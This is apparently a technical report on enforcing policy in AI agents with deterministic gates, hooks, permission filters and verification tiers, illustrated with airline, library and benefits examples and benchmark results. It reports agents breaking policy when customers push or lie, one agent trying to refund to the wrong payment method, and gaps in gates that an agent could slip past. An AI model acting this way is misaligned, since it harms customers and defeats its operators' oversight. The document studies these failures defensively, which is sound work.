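Every path now leads to either a verified customer or a fixed message with no booking details. For the second case, an airline could adapt an example from BeeAI's documentation. When a banned phrase appears, a custom rule adds a note explaining why the agent can't finish and forces it to call `final_answer` immediately. The model still writes that answer, so an airline that wants a fixed message should have code send it.

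Schneider also noted that blocking more than the policy requires never violates a safety property, so a harness that refused every request would still comply.

### Hooks, prompts and workflows compared

Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* compares several of these approaches on one task. Strands Agents is a developer kit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its steering hooks are checks that run before a tool call or after the model's reply. A hook can let the call or reply through, or block it and send the model the reason so that it tries again. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, ran the comparison, according to Strands Agents' *What We Learned from One Year of Building Production Agents*.

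The agent renewed library books. It had to check that the library had not recalled the book, look up the user's card number, renew for at most 30 days, send a confirmation afterwards and keep an encouraging tone. Liguori built five versions. The first had no instructions, the second had a short summary of the rules in its prompt, and the third had a long step-by-step procedure. The fourth used steering hooks, plus a separate policy engine for the 30-day limit. The fifth was a graph in which a specialised agent handled each stage. Liguori ran each version through six situations 100 times, and a run passed if the agent followed the required steps, called the tools correctly and kept the right tone.

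| Situation | No instructions | Short prompt | Long procedure | Steering hooks | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary renewal | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| user asks for 90 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| book recalled | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| user gives wrong card number | 0% | 57% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| user asks agent to be rude | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
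| user only asks which books they have | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| all 600 runs | 15.7% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| average input tokens | 1,870 | 2,329 | 9,879 | 3,346 | 3,116 |

The graph scored lower than the short prompt overall because its stages covered only renewals, so it failed 98 of the 100 runs in which the user only wanted to know which books they had. In the other five situations, it passed 96.6% of runs, while the short prompt passed 79%. By these figures, the short prompt scores higher overall only if purely informational questions make up more than about 15% of requests, and in this test they made up 16.7%.

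Strands Agents acknowledges that a stage that sorted requests by purpose would have handled that question correctly. It objects that users also combine requests, such as asking for a list of their books and a renewal of all of them, and that each new case complicates the graph. The objection is fair, but the developers of steering hooks also built the graph that the hooks outperformed.

Hooks never failed in 600 runs and a long written procedure failed once, so the test gives little reason to think that hooks are more reliable. Zero failures in 600 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%, and the test covered only six situations, fewer than a busy agent will meet. The clearer advantage of hooks is that they used about a third as many input tokens.

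The renewal hook's published code has gaps that these situations seem not to have exposed. It confirms that the agent has checked the status of a book, but not that it is the book being renewed, so an agent could check one book and renew another. An airline's identity gate with the same fault would accept proof of identity for one booking as permission to cancel another. A gate therefore has to inspect a call's arguments as well as the order of the steps. The hook also refuses every later renewal in the session once the agent has looked up any recalled book. And if the agent never looks up the user's card number, the hook has nothing to compare and lets the renewal through.

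Balaji and colleagues found the opposite for fixed workflows. They work for Observe.AI, which runs such workflows in its clients' call centres. Their test covered 703 simulated conversations in online shopping, loans and telecoms. One version of the agent had the whole procedure in a single prompt, and the other was a state machine that showed the model one stage at a time, with only that stage's tools. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or misordered any tool call, and otherwise scored the share of arguments it got right. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the prompt and 0.717 with the state machine. The smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 0.649 with the state machine, higher than GPT-4o with the prompt.

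For GPT-4o, almost all of the gain came from conversations in which something went wrong. When every tool worked and the customer supplied all the information, it scored 0.871 with the prompt and 0.873 with the state machine. When a tool failed, it scored 0.511 with the prompt and 0.857 with the state machine, because the agent with the prompt often carried on after the failure while the state machine stopped. These are old models, and newer ones may recover better without a state machine. The simulated customers also followed paths already in the procedure. None asked an unplanned question like the one about which books they had, so the test could not show the weakness that made the library graph fail.

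Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, isolated the effect of enforcement more cleanly. They gave agents purchasing projects whose steps depended on one another, and a simulated user who asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and changed the plan partway. They kept the model and projects the same while increasing how much the harness did. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model running without step-by-step reasoning, got 38% of projects entirely right. An accurate checklist on every turn raised that to 55%. An instruction stating what the checklist implied, such as "already done", raised it to 84%, and a gate that also blocked forbidden steps raised it to 98%.

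One exchange shows why the checklist helped so little. The user mentioned a finished step again without asking the model to repeat it. The model replied that the checklist already marked the step as done, and then repeated it.

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, the gate no longer did significantly better than the instruction. A gate compiled from the τ²-bench airline policy raised the same model's success from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy without it. In a third test, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text that a task had come due. Enforcing a model's judgement of whether the task was due made the smaller model do worse than it did with the transcript alone. Enforcement helped where violations were common and the recorded state was enough to identify them.

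### When the customer changes the subject

A customer halfway through the identity check may ask how much a second suitcase costs. If Salesforce's conditional transition is at the top of the router, that customer must finish the check first, because in the published example the section for common questions also comes after verification. Salesforce also allows the same transition inside a single subagent. If the airline puts it in the one that handles bookings, anyone can ask about suitcases, and only customers with a booking to discuss need a code.

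Rasa's "ordered blocks" are short sequences of steps that must run in a fixed order. When the customer raises another matter, the software pauses the block, deals with the new topic and can resume at the same step. Rasa's *Constraint Table* warns that the customer may never return to the block, so a block controls only what happens inside it. If an airline put the identity check in a block but left the cancellation tool without a `requires:` condition, a customer could leave the check unfinished and ask to cancel, and the tool would still be available. The tool needs its own condition, which applies whichever route the conversation takes.

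Customers may also answer questions before the agent asks them, for example by writing "cancel ABC123, I'm in the app, and yes, I know there's a fee." Rasa's blocks can accept these early answers and skip the matching questions while still running the steps in order. The developer can switch this off for a question that the customer has to hear before answering, as an airline might for the final confirmation.

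*PolicyGuide* (2026) is designed for customers with several requests open at once. Code records each request's status, while a second model reads the conversation, follows each request through a graph of the policy and alerts the agent to any missing steps. The customer can switch between requests without losing progress on any of them. However, the second model also judges whether the prerequisites are met, so the verdicts are no longer deterministic.

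The Strands team's broader objection to fixed workflows is that they go out of date. Developers used to split a job into stages because the models of the time couldn't manage it whole. Newer models could, so the developers no longer needed that code. This is a good argument against stages that exist to help the model, but a weaker one against an identity check, which the airline needs however capable the model becomes.

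Rasa's *Ordered Blocks* warns that the more of a skill a developer puts in a fixed sequence, the more scripted the conversation feels. It recommends two to five steps where regulation or correctness depends on the order. For the airline, those would be the five steps from identifying the customer to cancelling the booking, and the model can handle the suitcase question without a fixed sequence.

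## How does a system establish that a person is eligible for an answer?

The airline's gates in the last section all relied on `session.verified`, which is only as reliable as the evidence used to set it. If the harness sets the flag because a customer typed "I'm the passenger", anyone can open any booking. The evidence has to come from a source the user can't write to, such as a login or the company's own records, and ordinary code has to pass the result to the gate.

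### Why the user's word is not enough

A model that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell whether the sender has the authority to make a request. *SudoBench* (2026) tests agents on pairs of scenarios that differ in whether the sender has that authority. In the baseline condition, the harness gives the model no information about who sent the message, so the model receives the same input in both scenarios. The researchers found this default in every relative of the OpenClaw agent that they examined.

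A better model can't fix this, because a model that complies with a given input with probability p has a p(1 − p) chance of getting both halves right, which is at most 25%. Other conditions add facts that the harness can verify, such as the sender's name and a list of what that sender may do. In the last condition, the harness also blocks unauthorised calls, so the half that requires a refusal is always correct.

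Agents tend to read a record before checking whether they are permitted to, even when they can look up the facts that decide it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) examined this behaviour in 1,728 runs on 24 tasks. When given a checklist of what to verify, the models looked up the deciding facts themselves and got 97.2% to 100% of the access-restricted tasks right. Without the checklist, they often failed to recognise that reading a record required permission. If the system enforces a permission check before each read, the model doesn't need to recognise this. In its advice on authorised security testing, OpenAI tells developers to compare the calling identity with the approved scope before each sensitive tool call runs.

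### Comparing the caller with the record

A call centre often identifies callers by asking for a detail it already holds. If the harness puts the customer's record in the prompt for the model to check the caller's reply against, a caller may be able to trick the model into revealing the detail. *AI agent guardrails* (Pavez, 2026) describes how Replicant, which sells AI agents to call centres, avoids this. The agent collects an email address from the caller, and code compares it with the one on the account. The model never receives the stored address, so it can't disclose it.

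In the notation of the last section, the check might look like this:

```
function check_caller(account, typed_email):
    if failed_tries(account) >= 3: return "locked"
    if tidy(typed_email) == tidy(records[account].email):
        session.verified_account = account
        return "match"
    add_failed_try(account)
    return "no match"
```

The function returns only a verdict, without any data from the record. It also stores in the session which account the caller has proved they have a right to access. Later tools can read the account from there instead of taking it as an argument, so the model can't supply the wrong account number.

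Asking for a customer's email address is a weak check even if the software enforces it perfectly, because many people know the address. A passcode texted to the customer's phone is better evidence, since an impostor would need the phone. The limit on failed tries also means that a stranger who knows an account number can lock out its owner.

### Filtering documents by the reader's permissions

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to let a model answer from their internal documents. Software searches the documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, but these may include passages the person asking has no right to read. Once such a passage is in the prompt, the system relies solely on the model to keep it out of the answer.

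OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide from the makers of an open-source permission system, recommends filtering before the model runs. In the commonest version, the filter comes after the search:

```
user       = session.user                      # carl, from the login
candidates = search(question)                  # finds three documents
allowed    = those candidates for which can_view(user, document)
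run_model(question, context = allowed)         # only the roadmap is left
```

Alternatively, the system can first get a list of the documents Carl may read from the permission system, then search only those. Filtering after the search is simple, but it can leave the model with little to work from, since here two of the three results were documents Carl can't see. Filtering first avoids that, though the list may be very long.

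*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient on its own. Its example is an insurance officer who is allowed to see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. If the search returns both, only the filter keeps claim 4472 from reaching the model. Storing access labels with each passage lets the search itself exclude the claim. But when the policy changes, someone must rewrite every label, and the search uses the old permissions until then. The most sensitive documents can go in a separate store. The example system uses all three methods.

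The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a measurement in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. A working filter would have removed that material before it reached the prompt, so the figure probably shows how often protection depended entirely on the filter, not how often users saw unauthorised material.

Some designers have used a model to do the filtering. *ARBITER* (2025) used local models to judge whether a user's role permitted access and reached 85% accuracy, which its developers considered too low for deployment. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead uses ordinary code that checks the user's role and relationship to the subject of the document, and never reads the request. Users therefore can't gain access by inventing an emergency, but a real emergency doesn't gain them access either unless the policy provides for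 one.

Databases need finer permission checks than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes the right to see a particular person or company, the right to use a particular business area's data, and the right to see individual fields, such as salary. The system also has to check permissions before the agent asks the user to choose between matching records. If a manager asks about "Weber" and the agent asks which of two Webers they mean, one of whom is in a restricted file, the question reveals that the restricted Weber is on file.

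All these filters check the person who asks, but other people may also read the answer. Kolhe (2026) gives an example in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, in which a finance chief's agent answers in a shared Slack channel and shows executives' pay to junior analysts. Kolhe proposes that the agent use only information that every recipient is allowed to see. In a large channel that could be very little, so a private reply would often be more useful.

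### Account tiers for security work

Some answers are sensitive because of what the reader might do with them. For example, an attacker could break in with the same exploit that a company uses to test its defences. Operators can handle this by vetting people in advance. When an applicant passes the checks, the operator records a tier on their account. On each request, the server looks up the tier to decide which models and safeguards apply. The user can't change the tier by writing something in the conversation.

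OpenAI runs a programme of this kind called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the same capabilities help both network defenders and attackers, and that vetting won't prevent all misuse. Organisations must supply identification and describe their professional use. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, stronger account security, a physical security key and identity verification. The company refuses anyone whose verification shows they are under 18. The physical key is important because anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its access tier.

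| Approval | What it unlocks |
|---|---|
| none | standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | fewer refusals of security requests from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | fewer refusals from Astra as well; approved organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red, plus approval for the model | GPT-6 Cyber, from listed network addresses only |

The software defaults to the stricter setting. For example, an approved developer who forgets to name the tier in a request to GPT-6.1 Terra gets standard safeguards.

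A user's tier provides evidence about the person but little evidence about the task. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and an identity document can't show whether they are doing so. Approved users therefore still encounter some blocks and refusals.

Applicants who fail verification can try again if the process offers another attempt, but support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also granted access by mistake. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or an error rate.

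### Estimating a user's age

Vetting works better for a few thousand professionals than for the general public, so ChatGPT estimates its users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is active, changes in usage over time and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person talks about. If the model estimates that the owner may be under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

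When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age or lacks information about it, it applies the teenage version. This is a milder form of failing closed, because the account keeps working with some content removed. An adult can appeal by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI calls age prediction "not perfect" and gives no error rate on either page.

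The effect of such errors depends heavily on how many users are under 18. In an invented example, a service has a million accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and its classifier restricts 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| restricted | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| full access | 10,000 | 855,000 |

The service wrongly admits 10,000 minors and wrongly refuses 45,000 adults, and a third of the restricted accounts belong to adults. In general, if m is the share of minors, d the share of minors the classifier catches and f the share of adults it restricts by mistake, the adult share of restricted accounts is

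$$\frac{(1-m)f}{(1-m)f+md}.$$

If only 2% of users were minors, the same classifier would restrict 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so 73% of the restricted accounts would belong to adults.

Treating doubtful cases as minors means the service misses fewer minors but wrongly restricts more adults. Suppose that in the first example this raised the share of minors caught to 97% and the share of adults restricted to 15%. The service would catch 7,000 more minors and restrict 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the content harms a teenager and how much trouble the appeal causes an adult.

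Appeals correct only the errors that restrict adults. If two-thirds of the 45,000 restricted adults in the table proved their age, 15,000 would remain restricted. The 10,000 minors with full access would keep it, because they have no reason to appeal.

### Privacy and exclusion

An adult whom the classifier mistakes for a minor has to submit a face scan or an identity document to correct the error. OpenAI says it never receives either. Persona deletes them within seven days of verification and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Where verification is available, a user who objects to having their behaviour analysed can verify instead, and OpenAI then stops predicting their age. Persona's role limits who holds the scan or document, but the user still has to disclose either that or their behaviour.

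Some people can't make that choice because they lack the required ID. To verify an organisation for its developer platform, OpenAI may require an original, physical ID from a supported country, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* offers help with problems but no exceptions. People in regions without Daybreak can still use ChatGPT, a reasonable alternative for casual users that serves security professionals poorly.

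Some users on OpenAI's forum report being refused access after passing Persona's identity check. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complains that they were given no reason for the refusal and no means of appeal. A security researcher describes the same result in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, and says Anthropic's equivalent programme accepted them at once. These are individual accounts and don't show how common the problem is.

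The researcher received a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their "account is ineligible". These are different problems, because Persona can confirm who somebody is while OpenAI decides that the person doesn't qualify. An applicant who can't tell which happened doesn't know what to correct. There is a case for withholding some of the detailed reasons, since they would help impostors prepare their next attempt, but it is harder to defend having nobody who can review a mistake.

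### Public benefits

Eligibility for public benefits can be hard to determine even when the facts about a person are clear, because the rules are long and have many exceptions. A system can give a model the facts and rules and ask it to decide, or it can have the model collect the facts and use code to decide. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural health organisations, takes the second approach. GPT-4 extracts details such as age, monthly income and savings, and code applies formulas that people translated from government websites to assess whether the person is likely to qualify.

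*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 82 New York City benefit programmes, from tax credits to an air-conditioner subsidy. A language model played a member of a household of up to six people. The agent had the written requirements and asked questions one at a time until it was ready to decide which programmes the household qualified for. The researchers hand-wrote code for each programme to supply the correct answers.

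In the coded version, GPT-4o turned each programme's requirements into a Python function before the conversation began. The harness first ran the function with no information about the household. When the function needed a missing fact, such as whether anyone was a homeless youth, it stopped with an error. The harness then had the model ask about that fact and record the answer in a permitted form. The harness reran the function after each answer until it returned a verdict.

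The score was F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), scaled so that a perfect score is 100. TP is the number of correct approvals, FP the number of wrong approvals, and FN the number of wrong refusals.

| How GPT-4o reached the verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| asked questions, then decided | 40.8 |
| the same, with written reasoning before each step | 35.7 |
| ran code written from the requirements | 55.6 |

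Toles and colleagues emphasise the rise from 35.7 to 55.6, but the simplest version scored 40.8, so the gain over the better alternative is about 15 points. Without code, the models often decided before they had the facts they needed. Code prevented some of these premature decisions, but GPT-4o could still misread a requirement when writing the function. A score of 55.6 is far too low for deciding anybody's benefits. One of the researchers, playing the agent, got 35 of 39 decisions right. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

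A newer comparison, *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026), asked models to calculate taxes and benefits under 14 headings for 100 invented US households. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 10% of the reference answer 70.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 62.1%. These scores are informative about models working without tools. With access to PolicyEngine, a coded model of the tax and benefit rules, the tested models scored 100%. But PolicyEngine had also produced the reference answers, and the scoring program read the tool's result directly instead of the model's reply, so the 100% shows little more than PolicyEngine reproducing its own answers. The documentation for PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* states that the reference answers are "not administrative truth".

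Better instructions don't necessarily fix a model's errors about eligibility. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented spacecraft certification law with exceptions inside exceptions. The model got seven wrong, each time refusing a case that qualified. A prompt written to correct this reduced the wrong refusals to four but added 20 wrong approvals. A month later, most of the original errors had disappeared under the same model name, with no announcement of a change. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is piloting a competing rules engine in UK immigration cases. Even so, an agency that measures a hosted model's accuracy in March can't assume the same figure in April.

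Coded rules become outdated if the law changes and nobody edits them. In *Rules-as-Code vs SLMs for US Benefits Eligibility*, jcatster7 ran 199 test cases covering six US federal programmes under both the 2025 and 2026 rules. The results differed in 33 cases. In 30 of these only an amount changed, and in the other three a person gained or lost eligibility.

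## How does a gate decide whether a proposed action may go ahead?

In the notation of Reddy and colleagues, a gate on a tool call is the function

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{records}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result. If there are several gates, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first rejection. If none rejects the call, the tool runs as usual. Adding a gate can take very little code. Zhang and colleagues added theirs to τ²-bench by overriding one method that every tool call already passed through. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent harness with a third verdict, "prompt", which holds the call until a person confirms it.

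### A gate for cancellations

The airline's policy lets the agent cancel a trip that nobody has started to fly, provided at least one of four conditions holds. *GRADUS* (2026) sets them out in logical notation, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

$$\neg\,\text{flown} \wedge \bigl(\text{within 24 hours} \vee \text{airline cancelled} \vee \text{business} \vee (\text{insured} \wedge \text{covered reason})\bigr)$$

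The insurance covers health and weather. As code, the gate might look like this:

```
function cancellation_gate(tool, args, records, session):
    if tool != cancel_reservation:          return allow
    b = records.bookings[args.booking_code]
    if any flight in b is "flying" or "landed":
        return reject("The passenger has flown part of this trip.
                       Transfer the customer to staff.")
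    if now - b.purchase_time <= 24 hours:   return allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in b: return allow
    if b.cabin == "business":               return allow
    if b.insured and session.reason in [health, weather]:
        return allow
    return reject("This booking meets none of the four
                   conditions for cancellation.")
```

*LedgerAgent* (2026) contains a call that this gate would reject. A customer asks to cancel booking SI5UKW, and the agent proposes `cancel_reservation` with that code. Assuming no flight has left yet, the gate checks the four conditions. The customer bought the ticket more than 24 hours ago, the airline has not cancelled any flights, the cabin is basic economy and there is no insurance, so the gate reaches its last line and rejects the call, leaving the booking unchanged. In LedgerAgent's version, the model receives a sentence naming the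 booking and the rule, and the agent follows the policy.

Suppose the customer also has an insured economy ticket, bought last week, and says they are ill. The first three conditions fail again, but the record shows insurance and the session holds the reason "health", so the gate allows the call and the tool cancels the booking.

The gate got the insurance status from the airline's records and the reason for cancelling, illness, from the conversation. The cancellation tool in GRADUS accepts only a booking code, so the harness has to store the reason separately. If the model chooses what to store, this part of the check depends on the model. Reddy and colleagues describe the cancellation gate as checking the fare, timing, insurance and whether any flights have been flown, but they don't mention the reason.

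### Rules about order

Some preconditions depend on what happened earlier in the session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a call that is permitted only if the required approval came earlier in the same session. If neither the call nor the booking record shows that approval, the gate also needs the session's history, meaning the earlier calls with their arguments and results.

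*Soteria* (2026) applies an order rule that requires the agent to call a tool named `No-Flown` before cancelling a booking. The tool checks that nobody has flown any part of that trip. In the paper's example, the agent reads booking RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed call to a trial copy of the history, finds no earlier `No-Flown` call, blocks the cancellation and tells the agent to run the check first. The agent runs it, the check returns true, and the same cancellation goes through. The monitor compares booking codes as well as tool names, so a check on a different booking would not satisfy the rule.

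Kamath and colleagues built a whole language for such rules, called Agent-C. Their main example comes from the retail half of τ-bench, where the agent must identify a customer before opening an order. In simplified notation, the rule is:

```
before(
    get_order_details(order),             always,
    f = find_user_id_by_email(any email),
        f found a user  and  that user owns the order
                        and  the order exists
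)
```

The first line names the call that needs permission and the cases where the rule applies. The rest names the call that must come first and the conditions that connect the two. Leaving out the check that the order exists, the rule means

$$\forall t:\ \text{read}(t, o) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{identify}(t') \wedge \text{result}(t') = \text{owner}(o).$$

In words, for every step t that reads an order o, some earlier step t′ must have identified the owner of o.

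Agent-C tests each proposed call with Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It gives Z3 the rules and the history with the proposed call added at the end, and Z3 checks whether the session could still continue in some way that keeps every rule. Suppose a customer gives an order number, and the agent proposes to read that order at step 1. The rule requires the order's owner to be identified before the read. No earlier step did this and no later step can, so the statements contradict each other and Agent-C discards the call. If step 1 had identified the owner and step 2 were the read, the statements would be consistent and the call would run.

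A simple loop through the history would give the same answer here. The solver is more useful for combinations of rules and for rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it". Agent-C lets the agent open the file, because the agent can still close it later. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the history and runs the solver again. If the file is still open, the session ends in an error state. Agent-C can't make the agent close the file, which is consistent with Schneider's result about monitors.

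Agent-C also steers the model towards a call that the rules permit. With an open-weight model, it can control generation token by token, so if a finished call fails the test, it deletes the text back to the start of the tool's name and has the model generate again, with a penalty to discourage the same mistake. With a hosted model such as GPT-5, it has to discard the call and prompt the model again. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation for the model to use on its next attempt. In one retail task, the small open model Qwen3-8B first tried to read the order, and Agent-C rejected the call. The model then looked the customer up by name and zip code and completed the exchange. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks when Agent-C deleted and regenerated failed calls, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C prompted it again.

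### What does 100% conformance cover?

Agent-C raised the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The tests included 165 ordinary customer-service tasks and 34 in which the simulated customer pushed for something forbidden. Those 34 tasks account for much of the low starting point. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the rules in 107 of 115 ordinary retail tasks and 35 of 50 ordinary airline tasks, but in only 12 of the 34 tasks with a pushy customer. In one of those 34, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card.

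On the ordinary tasks, the agents also completed slightly more of the work:

| Model and domain | Kept the rules without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

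A run counts as a success here only if it also follows the rules, so preventing a violation can directly raise the score. Claude's gain of about 1.5 points on the airline tasks is only slightly larger than the reported margin of error. These tasks also come from the first version of the test, so they include the faulty ones on Princeton's list.

The 100% measures compliance with the rules as the researchers wrote them. Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds it consistent with those rules, so a lower score would have meant a bug. But the rules can be looser than the policy. The retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, while the published rule accepts the original method or anything with "gift_card" in its name. A gift card that isn't in the customer's account would pass this rule, though another check or the refund tool might still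 reject it.

The rule requiring the customer's consent has a similar weakness. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records an approval in the history. The agent calls this tool itself, so it can satisfy the rule after misreading the customer's reply, as in Rasa's card example. The identity rule proves only that the customer knows an email address, or a name and zip code. None of these rules applies to the wording of the agent's replies.

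### Choosing what happens after a match

In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, the author of a rule also chooses the response. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Their example concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The rule takes effect when the agent proposes a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the harness asks the user whether to go ahead. The developer has to write `is_to_family_member` as ordinary code, and the rule's reliability depends on the list of relatives that code uses.

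There are three other responses. `stop` ends the task, `invoke_action` carries out an action the developer chose in advance, and `llm_self_examine` shows the model which rule it has broken and prompts it for a different plan.

An AgentSpec check describes what is forbidden, so any action that no rule mentions goes ahead. A developer can reverse this for an action by listing what is permitted. One rule for a simulated household robot stops it from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule alone prevented 96 hazards. With the full set of rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

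The results for an agent that writes and runs code are less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which reports that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. By the paper's counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the fault. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one flag in six was therefore a false alarm, which matters less when a person is asked about the flagged program than when the program is simply stopped.

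Kamath and colleagues rewrote the retail and airline policies as AgentSpec rules to compare AgentSpec with Agent-C. On three open Qwen3 models, average conformance was 38% without any guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. In one run with AgentSpec, the agent correctly identified a customer and then opened an order belonging to someone else. The same team wrote the rules for both systems, so the gap may partly reflect how it wrote the AgentSpec rules. With the largest model, though, the agent completed 38.7% of ordinary airline tasks under AgentSpec and 35.8% under Agent-C.

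### Does blocking forbidden calls help the agent finish the job?

A gate could raise the success rate even though it can only prevent actions. In the airline test, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. Reddy and colleagues set out to measure this effect.

Four gates check the airline agent's proposed actions. The first blocks cancellations that fail the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown. The second blocks changes to a booking's checked bags that charge the wrong amount or remove bags. The third blocks any change to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks changes to a record until the agent has read it during the session. GPT-4o mini attempted all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without them.

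Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Because five runs per task is a small number, the researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points. The agent also became more consistent, as its chance of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) rose from 8% to 26%.

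If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in the tasks where they blocked something:

| Tasks | Number | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a gate blocked at least one call | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 points |
| no gate blocked anything | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 points |

The first group makes up 52% of the tasks and the second 48%, so the overall gain is

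$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 \text{ points}.$$

The gates did nothing in the second group, and that group's gain is small enough to be due to chance. About 10 points is therefore a fairer estimate of the gates' effect than 12.4.

Gates are especially useful when the customer misleads the agent. In task 48, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded in all 16 runs under the various settings. Without them, no setup succeeded more than once in 16 runs. The gate works here because it reads the purchase time from the database. A more emphatic prompt would not help much, since the agent already has the rule but has the wrong facts.

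GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The size of this gain is very uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the experiment. The gain again came from the tasks where a gate blocked something. In those 18 tasks, successful runs doubled from 30 to 60 out of 90. In the other 32 tasks, they fell slightly, from 123 to 119 out of 160.

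Gains may be smaller elsewhere, because Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the same policy that the tasks test, and the repeat used new seeds but the same tasks. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and the same gates produced a gain of 30 points on eight tasks picked for this kind of failure. Some of the benefit may come from the rejection messages, which tell the agent what it did wrong. The experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the block.

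Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found no such gain. They wrote policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and checked every call by five Qwen models in τ²-bench against those policies. The checks reduced the number of forbidden calls from at least 33 to none, but the agents' success rate did not change significantly when they were told which rule they had broken and given a hint. The gate that Zhang and colleagues added to the airline test helped one model and made no difference to another that rarely broke the policy. Gates stopped the forbidden calls in all these experiments, but whether the agent then finished the task varied.

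### How often does a gate block the wrong call?

Reddy and colleagues looked for their gates' mistakes by comparing each blocked call with the task's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution doesn't make that call, and as false if it does. A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were correct. They also took the four gates above, added one for basic economy bookings that they had left out of the main experiment, and removed each of the five in turn.

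| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |
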